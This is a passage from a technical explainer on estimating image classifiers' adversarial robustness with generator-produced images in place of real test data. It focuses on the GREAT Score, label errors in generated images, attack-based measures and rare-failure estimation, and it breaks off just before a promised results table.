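# Measuring a classifier's adversarial robustness with generated images instead of a test set

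## What robustness evaluation measures, and why the test data may be missing

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are easy to fool with deliberate changes to an image that are too small for a person to see. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes. To measure it, researchers usually take a few thousand real, labelled images that were not used in training, alter each one to try to fool the classifier, and count how many still get the right label.

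That procedure requires the test images, which an outside auditor often doesn't have. Suppose a hospital wants an independent check on a scan classifier before buying it. The scans used to develop it came from patients elsewhere, and the seller may have no right to share them. The auditor can instead draw test images from a generative model, a program that turns random noise into new images, and measure robustness on those. Li, Chen and Ho (2023) proposed the best-known method of this kind, the GREAT Score, as a way to judge a classifier without real data and without running any attack.

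### Scores, norms and perturbations

A classifier with $K$ classes is a function $f$ that maps an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, to $K$ raw scores, called logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Logits have no fixed scale, so people often convert them into confidences between 0 and 1, and there are two common ways to do it. Softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into

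$$\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which makes the confidences add up to 1. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, treats each logit on its own, and the results need not add up to anything in particular. Take logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The order is the same, so the prediction is too, but the top class leads by 0.42 in one case and by 0.15 in the other. Dividing the logits by a constant first (the temperature) also changes the confidences and leaves the prediction alone. All this would be bookkeeping, except that the GREAT Score is an average of exactly this lead, the confidence margin, up to a constant factor and with negative values set to zero.

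An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to make the classifier change its answer. Two norms are standard for measuring the size of $\delta$. The $L_2$ norm is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

The difference is easiest to see on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, where each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses limits of 0.5 in $L_2$ and 8/255 in $L_\infty$ for these images. The $L_\infty$ limit lets every number change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The $L_2$ limit applies to all the changes combined, so an attacker can change every number by about 2.3 steps or a single number by half its range. Researchers pick such limits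 so that the true label should stay the same.

Attacks within these limits can reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. On the RobustBench leaderboard for $L_2$ perturbations of CIFAR-10, a model trained in the standard way correctly labels 94.78% of clean images and 0.00% of attacked ones. The best robust model that Croce and colleagues list in the same category correctly labels 95.74% of clean images and 82.32% of attacked ones.

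### Robust accuracy and global robustness

For one image, the natural measure is the minimal perturbation, $\Delta_{\min}(x)$: the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction, or zero if the classifier already has the image wrong. There are two ways to turn this into a number for the whole classifier. Write $P$ for the distribution of images that the classifier is supposed to handle. Then

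$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\Delta_{\min}(x)>\varepsilon\big], \qquad \Omega(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\Delta_{\min}(x)\big].$$

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under any perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$. Global robustness is the average size, over the data distribution, of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. If you plot robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$, global robustness is the area under the curve, whereas a leaderboard reports the curve's height at one value of $\varepsilon$.

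So robust accuracy and global robustness can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A's prediction changes at a perturbation of 0.6 on every image, while classifier B's changes at 0.1 on half of the images and at 1.5 on the other half. If perturbations are limited to 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. But A's global robustness is 0.6 and B's is 0.8. Both rankings are valid, so even a method that estimated global robustness perfectly would not always rank classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy.

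Rankings of real models change when the limit changes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, while varying $\varepsilon$ around the usual values. Under $L_2$, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places, and under $L_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two.

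### Attacks bound from above, certificates from below

Nobody can compute $\Delta_{\min}$ exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. People can instead bound $\Delta_{\min}$ from above and below.

An attack searches for a perturbation that flips the classifier's prediction. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. For example, if the attack finds a perturbation of length 0.8, the minimal one is at most 0.8. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no perturbation smaller than some size $r$, the certified radius, can flip the prediction. Likewise, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound.

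An attack may fail because it is too weak, even if the model is not robust. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A stronger set of attacks lowered the same model's measured robust accuracy to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues reran one of those attacks with 30 random starting points instead of one, it fell to 7.40%. Certificates instead underestimate robustness, often by a lot, especially when the certification method played no part in the model's training.

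Four tools come up constantly in this literature:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and after each step pulls it back inside the permitted distance.
- The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed distance. It minimises the squared $L_2$ length of the perturbation plus a penalty for as long as the correct class stays ahead, so its result is a direct (over-)estimate of $\Delta_{\min}$.
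- AutoAttack is the stronger set of attacks in the story above. It runs four in sequence, each on the images that withstood the ones before: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack called FAB that looks for short perturbations, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs.
- RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

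*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) names AutoAttack as the current standard tool for evaluating it. Both are slow. In the runs that Croce and colleagues timed, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to evaluate one CIFAR-10 model under $L_\infty$, and 15.1 hours to evaluate another under $L_2$.

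### Reasons to do without a test set

The most obvious reason the test data may be missing is privacy. Medical scans and photographs of faces belong to the people in them, in a sense the law often recognises, and an audit that requires copies of them creates a privacy risk in order to measure the risk from adversarial attacks. Li and colleagues imagine a remote third-party auditor who sees neither the data nor the inside of the model.

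Generated images do not remove the second restriction, black-box access. An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or the gradients (the derivatives that PGD uses to choose the direction of each step). Three of AutoAttack's four components need gradients, so even with generated images, this evaluator has to use either a black-box attack such as Square Attack or a score that depends only on outputs. The GREAT Score is such a score, provided that the outputs include a confidence for every class. It combines a source of images with a way of scoring the classifier on them, and the two can be used separately. An evaluator with gradient access can also run AutoAttack on generated images, as Li and colleagues do for comparison.

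Sampling error is a reason to consider alternatives to a test set even when data is plentiful. A test set is a finite sample from $P$, and a different sample could produce a different ranking of the models. Li and colleagues ranked ImageNet models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 10,000 randomly chosen images, repeated the draw 100 times, and compared each ranking with the one from all 50,000 test images. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite, was 0.907 ± 0.0256. They conclude that AutoAttack's rankings vary notably when the test set is too small or unrepresentative.

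Li and colleagues say RobustBench uses 10,000 random images by default, but Croce and colleagues describe a fixed set of 5,000, the same for every model. Using a fixed set makes the ranking repeatable, but not more representative.

The bigger difficulty is that 0.907 looks too low for sampling error to explain. On 10,000 images, a robust accuracy of around 30% has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. Later in the paper, Li and colleagues compare five ImageNet models, and the closest two have leaderboard accuracies of 26.24% and 25.32%. Random draws should seldom swap even those two. Yet five models would fit the published figure suspiciously well. Swapping one pair of neighbours in a list of five gives a correlation of exactly 0.9, and 93 trials with one such swap plus 7 with none give a mean of 0.907 and a standard deviation of 0.0256.

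This is a reconstruction from two numbers, and Li and colleagues don't say alongside the result how many models they ranked. If it is right, almost every subset ranking differed from the full ranking by one swap, which looks more like a fixed mismatch between two sets of runs than chance in drawing the subsets. If they ranked many models with closely spaced accuracies, sampling would explain more of the difference. Either way, a finite test set gives a ranking with some error, and this experiment is weak evidence about how much.

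### What the generator replaces

A generator takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers usually drawn from a standard normal distribution, and returns an image $G(z)$. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it over many small steps. A conditional generator also takes a class $y$, which the evaluator can use as the image's label.

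An evaluator who has a generator can replace the unknown distribution $P$ with the distribution of $G(z)$ and estimate the average minimal perturbation over that. New images are easy to generate, so the evaluator can make the sampling error as small as time allows. Drawing a million images instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of the average over the generator's distribution, but it doesn't bring that distribution any closer to $P$.

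"Data-independent" means only that the evaluator holds no real data; the generator was still trained on some. For their main experiments, Li and colleagues used ready-made generators trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the same datasets the tested classifiers were built for, which is nearly the most favorable case possible. Their audit of six online face-analysis services is closer to what an outside auditor would face, because the generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a public collection of celebrity portraits, and the services did not disclose the details of their models.

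The hospital in the earlier example faces a harder problem, because a good generator of scans requires a large collection of scans. Unless a suitable public collection exists, the data's owner has to train the generator and hand it over. The auditor must then trust the owner's work, and the owner must consider how much of the training data could leak through the generator. Moving the need for real data to an earlier stage, and often to another party, can be well worth doing, but the method still depends on that data.

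### Where the idea came from

Li, Chen and Ho's *GREAT Score* first appeared as a short workshop paper at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision and used only GANs. A longer preprint followed in 2023. Li and colleagues presented the work as a poster at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, on 13 December 2024. This version also covers diffusion models and includes the audit of face-analysis services.

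Averaging a robustness measure over many inputs and using generators in robustness research both predate the work of Li, Chen and Ho. The averaging goes back at least to 2018, when, as they acknowledge, Ruan and colleagues defined global robustness as an average certified radius over a test set, for perturbations measured by the number of altered entries. Generators were used in attacks before anyone used them for measurement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists work in which a GAN produces the perturbation to add to a real image, work in which it produces whole adversarial images within a norm limit, and work that drops the limit. All of these use the generator to find inputs that break a classifier, whereas Li, Chen and Ho use it to supply ordinary images in place of a test set.

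## Producing labelled test inputs with a generator

A test set supplies images together with their correct labels, so whatever replaces it has to supply both. Li and colleagues get the two from a conditional generator, in this order:

1. Pick one of the $K$ classes at random and call it $y$.
2. Draw a latent vector $z$.
3. Run the generator on $z$ and $y$ to get an image, $G(z|y)$.
4. Record $y$ as the image's correct label.

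The classifier under test receives only the image, and its confidence in $y$ counts as its confidence in the correct class. Li and colleagues use 500 such images.

The first step also sets how common each class is. Picking classes with equal probability suits CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have the same number of test images in every class, but it wouldn't suit the hospital. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, picking "tumour" and "no tumour" with equal probability gives tumours half the weight in the average instead of one percent. The auditor may well want that, but the result is no longer an average over the patients the hospital sees. When there are many classes, 500 images are also too few to cover them all. Random picks would reach only about 390 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

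### Three sources of labels

When an evaluator asks a conditional generator for a dog, the image is labelled "dog" without anyone checking that it shows one. The label is more likely to be wrong when the request is text, as with many diffusion models. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) describes prompts consisting only of a class name that produced a completely different object because the name had a second meaning, just as "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. It proposes giving the model a real training image of the class along with the name, but an evaluator who has no real images cannot do this.

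The evaluator can also generate the images first and label them afterwards. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) calls this the image-first direction, in which a second, expert model assigns the labels. In their audit of face-analysis services, Li and colleagues use a separate classifier to supply the gender labels. The generator then doesn't need to accept a class as input, but the score measures agreement with the annotating model. If that model and the classifier under test learned from similar data, they may share mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a correct answer.

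People are the third source of labels. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) showed each image to two crowd workers, who named the class they saw or answered that the image belonged to none. The researchers used an extra question with an obvious answer to exclude careless workers, and they discarded images on which the two workers disagreed. Of the three sources, only this one shows what a person would call the image. But the discarded images are the hard ones, so a robustness score computed on the rest is probably too high.

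Screening images with a classifier makes that bias worse. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, keep a generated image as a starting point only if the classifier under test assigns it to the requested class with sufficient confidence and a large enough lead over the runner-up. This is reasonable for finding faults but would be circular for the GREAT Score, which is itself an average of such leads.

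### What a wrong label does to the score

Suppose a share $\eta$ of the images carry wrong labels. Let $m_r$ be the classifier's mean score on the correctly labelled images and $m_w$ its mean score on the others. The overall mean is

$$(1-\eta)\,m_r+\eta\,m_w .$$

When the generator draws a cat when given the label "dog" and the classifier correctly answers "cat", the confidence margin for "dog" is negative and the score is zero. So if the classifier is right about all the mislabelled images, $m_w=0$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $m_r=0.50$, the mean score falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

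The loss may be smaller in practice, because mislabelled images are likely to be unusual ones on which the classifier would have had a small lead even with the right labels. If they would have scored only 0.25 with the right labels, in a set that would have averaged 0.50, the mean falls to 0.475. Mislabelling can also raise a classifier's score. If the classifier repeats the generator's mistake and answers "dog" for the cat, it gets a positive score on an image it misclassified.

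Mislabelled images affect rankings less than absolute scores. If every classifier loses a tenth of its score, the order stays the same. The order can change only when the mislabelled images affect two classifiers differently, but a few such images may be enough. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the five highest GREAT Scores run from 0.507 to 0.583, and the smallest gap among them is 0.009. A single image can contribute at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}/500\approx 0.0025$ to the mean, so four images could close that gap.

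When robust accuracy is measured, a mislabelled image counts as a failure even before the attack if the classifier identifies it correctly. Li and colleagues don't measure the label errors in their generated CIFAR-10 images, but their results put a limit on them. When they ran AutoAttack on the 500 images, the best classifier still gave the recorded label on 90.6%, so it disagreed with the label on at most 47 images before the attack. Unless the classifier shares the generator's mistakes, at most 9.4% of the labels are wrong, and probably far fewer, since some of those 47 will be ordinary successes of the attack. For ImageNet, where the best classifier reached only 30.6%, the limit is too loose to be useful.

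### How often generators miss the requested class

Maryam and colleagues give the most relevant figures, because they recorded how a classifier labelled newly generated images before doing anything else to them. They generated 100 images per generator and task. The tasks included MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (digits photographed on house numbers). The GANs were conditional, and the diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that they trained further on each dataset. The last two columns of the table give the share of images that the classifier assigned to the requested class.

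| Task | Classifier's reported accuracy | GAN images | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.46% | 99% | 87% |
| SVHN | 95.20% | 84% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.38% | 69% | 87% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 75.00% (all classes) | 85% | 87% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 75.00% (all classes) | 99% | 73% |

When the classifier disagrees with a generated image's label, either the classifier or the label may be wrong, which is why the accuracy column matters. On CIFAR-10, the classifier agreed with the diffusion model's labels about as often as with the dataset's own, which suggests the diffusion model made few label errors. It agreed with the GAN's labels 17 points less often, at 69%. That GAN was small and much weaker than the one Li and colleagues use, so the 69% is more a warning about weak generators than an estimate for theirs.

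Studies in which people judged the images report much worse rates, but those images came from searches for inputs that make the classifier fail. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five tools that start from an input with a known label and alter it until the classifier changes its answer. They then asked 220 people what the resulting images showed. An image fails this check if people recognise no class in it, or recognise a different class from the intended one. On house numbers, the second failure was far more common. People saw a digit in 90% of the images from Sinvad, a tool that alters latent vectors, but only 9% of those images still showed the original digit, compared with 38% across all five tools.

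Riccio and Tonella also ran Sinvad with BigGAN, the generator that Li and colleagues use for ImageNet. The two assessors agreed on only 10 of 20 images, and they rejected 4 of those 10 as showing no real object. Another BigGAN-based tool keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, and all of its images were accepted and kept their labels. BigGAN's reliability evidently depends on how far the latent vectors are from those for which it works well.

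The human-judged rates overstate how often labels are wrong in a GREAT Score evaluation, which uses plain random draws. The search selects images that fool a classifier, and turning a 5 into a real 6 is an easy way to do that. Random draws are not selected this way, and they stay where the generator works best. Maryam and colleagues' later figures have the same problem. After their search with larger steps on CIFAR-10, both assessors recognised an object in 54 of 87 diffusion images, and 37 of those 54 showed the intended class.

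Software is a poor substitute for the human check. Riccio and Tonella tried two automated validators, which accept an image if a network trained on the original data can reconstruct it well. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including those that people rejected. Such validators only measure whether an image resembles the training data, so they would also accept a clear picture of the wrong class.

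Label errors can also come from the generator's training data. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained class-conditional diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) with a growing share of random wrong labels, then used a separately trained classifier to check whether the generated images matched the requested class. They matched substantially less often as the share of wrong labels grew. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard quality measure that compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, hardly changed.

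### Scoring the generator

Li and colleagues chose their generators by a different quality measure, the Inception Score. From a public library of trained GANs they took the one with the highest score for each dataset: StyleGAN2 for CIFAR-10, at 10.477, and BigGAN for ImageNet, at 99.705. The score comes from running the generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(k\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(k)\big)\Big).$$

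Here $p(k\mid x)$ is Inception's confidence in class $k$ for image $x$, $p(k)$ is its average over all generated images, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is high when Inception assigns each image to one class with high confidence and the images fall into many classes. If Inception gave every image a confidence of 1 in a single class and the images were spread evenly over ten classes, the score would be exactly 10. StyleGAN2 can exceed that on a ten-class dataset because Inception sorts the images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For the same reason, comparing 10.477 with 99.705 doesn't show which generator is better.

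The Inception Score formula does not include the requested class $y$, so swapping all the "cat" and "dog" labels would not change the score. A generator that repeated one perfect image per class would also score very well. The score is therefore evidence that the images are recognisable and varied in class, but not that their labels are right.

A better check is to calculate a measure such as FID separately for each class and average the results, as *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) does. This class-wise FID compares the images generated as dogs with real images of dogs, so cats among the generated images would raise the score. The check requires real images of every class, but whoever trained the generator has those and could share the result.

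Li and colleagues computed GREAT Scores for CIFAR-10 classifiers using five GANs (LSGAN, GGAN, SAGAN, SNGAN and StyleGAN2) and one diffusion model (DDPM). Generators with higher Inception Scores gave classifier rankings that agreed more closely with RobustBench's.

The six generators differ in much more than their Inception Scores. This is a bigger concern than coincidence, since chance would make the two orders match exactly only once in 720 tries. The generators date from 2017 to 2020, when GANs improved in detail, variety and presumably faithfulness to the requested class, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these improvements. All six also share one dataset and one set of classifiers, so an oddity in either would affect every point. The original DDPM for CIFAR-10 doesn't take a class as input, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they labelled its images. The result is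 a reason to prefer a good generator to a bad one, which is uncontroversial, but it doesn't show how good a generator has to be, or that the pattern would hold for scans.

Even a fixed generator has a setting that affects the outcome. StyleGAN2 first converts $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$, and a common trick called truncation pulls $w$ towards its average $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0<\psi\le 1.$$

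A lower $\psi$ gives more typical and recognisable images with less variety. Merabishvili and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 images that they had steered close to the boundary between two classes. People accepted 13 of 25 images without truncation and 17 of 25 at $\psi=0.6$, while a standard measure of variety fell from 0.424 to 0.383. The difference of four images is small but in the expected direction.

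Merabishvili and colleagues add that truncation typically raises classifiers' confidence. Lowering $\psi$ to get cleaner labels would therefore probably raise every GREAT Score, even if the classifiers stayed the same. Scores are comparable only at the same $\psi$, and Li and colleagues don't state the value they used.

### Probabilistic programs

A GAN learns what a class looks like from examples, whereas a probabilistic program has much of that knowledge written in by hand. The program is a hierarchy of random choices, some of which depend on others. For a handwritten letter, it might sample the number of strokes, then the shape of each stroke, then where each one starts. It takes a class as input and produces a new example on every run. Training only adjusts the probabilities to fit real examples, so an expert can build knowledge of what makes a letter an A directly into the structure.

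Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that such programs suit robustness measurement better than other ways of describing the inputs. They want samples that are meaningful to people, easy to draw in large numbers, and far from the true class boundaries, where the correct answer changes (as opposed to the classifier's answer).

The last condition, that every sample lies further from the true boundaries than the perturbation limit, prevents the evaluation from counting correct answers as failures. If the limit is 0.5 and a generated 4 lies at a distance of 0.3 from images that really are 9s, an attacker can turn the 4 into a real 9 without exceeding the limit. A perfect classifier would then change its answer to 9, and the evaluation would count that as a failure.

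Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this property to an ideal program but don't measure it for the one they use, which draws handwritten characters in 50 classes. Their main experiment doesn't need correct labels, because it only tests whether the classifier's prediction stays the same under perturbation. But a classifier that gives the same answer to every image would pass this test perfectly, so comparing classifiers also requires checking whether their predictions are correct.

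The generator also has to be feasible to write. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) notes that methods based on hand-built models of the input are restricted to simple or well-structured domains. Riccio and Tonella's results show that such methods work much less well elsewhere. One of the five tools they tested represents digits as editable curves. On MNIST, people recognised a digit in all of its images, and 93% kept the intended label. On house numbers, those figures fell to 61% and 9%, and for ImageNet they found no workable representation. Writing a generator for chest scans would be a research project in itself.

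### Is label ambiguity out of scope?

Li, Chen and Ho acknowledge that the GREAT Score relies on generated images belonging to the requested class. To support this assumption, they cite the Inception Scores, the rank correlation between GREAT Score and RobustBench, and theorems showing that some GANs converge to the true data distribution under certain conditions. They concede that some images may be ambiguous between classes, but say that robustness evaluation typically deals with well-defined, distinctive labels and that label ambiguity is beyond the scope of their method.

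This is weak support for the claim that the generated images are labelled correctly. Li and colleagues don't show that StyleGAN2 or BigGAN meets the conditions of the theorems. The Inception Score doesn't depend on the labels, and the rank correlation would hardly change if wrong labels lowered every classifier's score by the same proportion. The reply about ambiguity concerns images with no single right label. It doesn't address mislabelled images, which have a right label that differs from the one recorded. A generator can produce these even when the classes are as distinct as cats and dogs.

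Label errors probably matter little for ranking CIFAR-10 classifiers, since the error rate is likely to be well under 10% and the errors are likely to affect the classifiers in similar ways. Wrong labels also mostly lower the score, which is the safer direction for a number that Li and colleagues present as a lower bound. Medical scans are a harder case because doctors often disagree about what a scan shows, so the labels are not distinctive. The privacy argument for generated images is also strongest for medical scans.

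An auditor could have people check the images. With two people per image, a set of 500 takes 1,000 judgements, and the same set can be used to test every classifier. Workers on a crowdsourcing site can judge that many photographs in an afternoon, but scans would need radiologists.

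## Attacking generated inputs within a norm bound

An evaluator can attack labelled images from a generator the same way researchers attack a test set, because PGD, the CW attack and AutoAttack all start from an image and its label, wherever the image came from. Images that the classifier already gets wrong need no attack and count as zero.

### Three measures from one attack

Let $\hat\Delta_i$ be the length of the shortest successful perturbation that the attack finds for image $i$. The evaluator can then report three things:

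- robust accuracy at a chosen size $\varepsilon$, which is the share of images with $\hat\Delta_i>\varepsilon$;
- mean distortion, which is the average of all the $\hat\Delta_i$;
- the whole curve of robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a generator produces five images. The classifier gets one wrong from the start, and the attack fools it on the other four with perturbations of length 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3. Robust accuracy at 0.5 is 40%, because two of the five images withstand every perturbation of that size that the attack tried. Mean distortion is $(0+0.2+0.4+0.6+1.3)/5=0.5$. The curve starts at 80% and drops by 20 points at each of the four lengths. The area under it is

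$$0.2(0.8)+0.2(0.6)+0.2(0.4)+0.7(0.2)=0.5,$$

which is the mean distortion again.

The last image contributes more than half of that mean. If its perturbation had length 2.3 instead of 1.3, mean distortion would rise to 0.7 and robust accuracy at 0.5 would stay at 40%. Leaving out failed attacks also biases the mean. If the attack found nothing for the last image and the evaluator left it out, the mean of the other four would be 0.3, and the classifier would look less robust because that image was too hard to attack. Like any result from an attack, all three measures are upper bounds.

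The CW attack looks for the shortest perturbation, so one run per image gives all three measures. AutoAttack uses a fixed perturbation size, so each run gives one point on the curve. Li and colleagues drew a curve for 500 generated CIFAR-10 images by running AutoAttack at sizes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. That range is too short to recover the mean distortion, because the area under a curve that stops at 1 can't exceed 1. The CW attack's mean distortion on generated images ranged from 1.084 to 1.943 across the 17 classifiers they tested.

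At a perturbation size of 0.5, AutoAttack left the same 17 classifiers with robust accuracies between 77.6% and 90.6%, higher than their RobustBench figures on natural images. The rank correlation between these accuracies and mean distortion is about 0.85. One classifier is 13th by robust accuracy and 7th by mean distortion. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because ten of the 17 accuracies lie within four points of each other, or 20 images out of 500. The CW runs also used only 200 steps and may have overestimated the distances more for some classifiers than for others. Still, if two attack-based measures agree only this well on generated images, a score that runs no attack can't be expected to match either of them perfectly.

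### The choice of size

In the five-image example, robust accuracy is 60% at a perturbation size of 0.3 and 20% at 0.7. The ranking of classifiers can also change with the size. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 10,000 natural CIFAR-10 test images and found a correlation of 0.9485 between the rankings at 0.3 and 0.7.

They describe this as "only" 0.9485 and use it to argue that the GREAT Score and AutoAttack needn't agree perfectly. It helps to convert the figure into places on a leaderboard. With $M$ models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

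$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of places by which a model moves. Li and colleagues don't give $M$ for this comparison, but with their usual 17 models, $\sum d^2=42$ gives exactly 0.9485. If no model had moved by more than one place, the sum could be at most 17, so at least one moved by two or more. The typical (root-mean-square) move is about 1.6 places.

A reordering this mild matters to a buyer choosing between two similar classifiers, but hardly at all to one separating strong classifiers from weak ones. Scionis and colleagues found much larger shifts among their 20 CIFAR-10 models, so the effect evidently depends on which models and perturbation sizes are compared. Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose a size, but a fixed-size attack must then be rerun at each size, which multiplies the computation.

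### Gradients, queries and black-box access

Most of that computation goes into gradients. According to Li and colleagues, the CW attack normally takes 1,000 optimisation steps for each of 9 settings of its penalty weight. That makes 9,000 gradient computations for one image and 4.5 million for 500. In their AutoAttack runs on generated CIFAR-10 images, one image took between 3.6 and 61 seconds on a single graphics processor, depending on the classifier. At that rate, 500 images take between half an hour and eight and a half hours, and a 20-point curve would take about a week for the slowest classifier.

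An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass through the network. With black-box access to only the output scores, the attacker could estimate the gradient by changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers in turn, but this takes over 3,000 queries for a single step. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. It still needs enough queries for costs to build up when each one is a call to a paid service. Li and colleagues attacked one online face-analysis service with at most 100 queries per image. At that limit, testing four groups of 500 generated faces could take up to 200,000 calls.

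A black-box attack gives the evaluator a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch et al., 2023) compares many attacks on the same undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, using natural images. With an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, the black-box Square Attack left a robust accuracy of 19.67%, while a targeted version of PGD with automatic step sizes left 0.11%, so an evaluator limited to Square Attack would have greatly overestimated the classifiers' robustness. Under the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 the difference was small (0.25% against 0.00%), so the looseness of the bound also depends on the norm.

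### How often random perturbations succeed

An evaluator without gradients can ask an easier question. Instead of asking whether any perturbation within the limit succeeds, they can ask what share of them do. For an image $x$ and a size $r$, the failure rate is

$$p(x)=\Pr\big[f \text{ changes its prediction at } x+\delta\big],\qquad \delta \text{ uniform over } \|\delta\|\le r .$$

The evaluator chooses a tolerated failure rate $t$ and counts the image as robust if $p(x)\le t$. With $t=0$, this is essentially the worst-case definition. Li, Zhao and colleagues call the share of images with $p(x)\le t$ the cumulative robustness function, $R(t)$. They allow $t>0$ because ordinary networks are almost never robust to every perturbation, and because defences that add random noise can counter attacks when failures are rare enough.

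A tiny failure rate is weak protection without such a defence, because attackers don't choose perturbations at random. Suppose the classifier's lead over the runner-up class changes linearly with the input, at the same rate $a$ for each of the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. If every pixel changes by a random amount between $-r$ and $r$, most of the changes cancel, and the change in the lead has a standard deviation of $ar\sqrt{784/3}\approx 16ar$. An attacker who changes every pixel by $r$ in the harmful direction reduces the lead by $784ar$, about 48 times that standard deviation. If the lead is ten standard deviations, random perturbations succeed about once in $10^{23}$ tries under a normal approximation, while the attacker needs only about a fifth of the permitted change per pixel.

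### Estimating very small failure rates

Failure rates that small are hard to measure. The obvious approach is to draw $N$ images from the generator and then $M$ random perturbations of each, but with $M=100{,}000$, an image whose failure rate is $10^{-10}$ will almost certainly show no failures. Li, Zhao and colleagues combine two methods to avoid this problem.

The cheap way uses the margin, here the raw score of the originally predicted class minus the highest other score. A perturbation succeeds when the margin becomes negative. If $r$ is small, the change in the margin is roughly a sum of many small independent contributions, one per pixel, so over random perturbations the margin is close to normally distributed. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

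$$p(x)\approx \Pr\big[\mathcal N(0,1)>\mu/\sigma\big].$$

A margin with mean 6 and standard deviation 1 gives a failure rate of about $10^{-9}$. Estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ takes only 200 perturbations, but the computed failure rate extrapolates far beyond the margins observed in those 200. If the true ratio $\mu/\sigma$ is 6, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.3, and raising the estimate from 5.7 to 6.3 lowers the computed failure rate by a factor of 40.

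The expensive way, adaptive multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps:

1. Draw 200 random perturbations of the image and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the lowest margins, and make the highest margin among them the new threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 200 again, and move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin back above the threshold.
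4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the prediction changes.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If nine rounds pass and 30% of the final set are failures, the estimate is $0.1^9\times0.3=3\times10^{-10}$. The method needs scores but no gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed at most 20 rounds, with ten random moves per copy in each round.

Their algorithm, ACE, runs splitting on a few of the images and the normal approximation on all of them. For the images with both estimates, it fits a straight line relating the logarithms of the two, then uses that line to correct the approximation for the remaining images. They tested it on a handwriting classifier, with perturbations bounded in $L_\infty$ norm, and repeated each setting 30 times. The table gives the mean of $R(t)$ in percent, with its standard deviation over the repeats in brackets.

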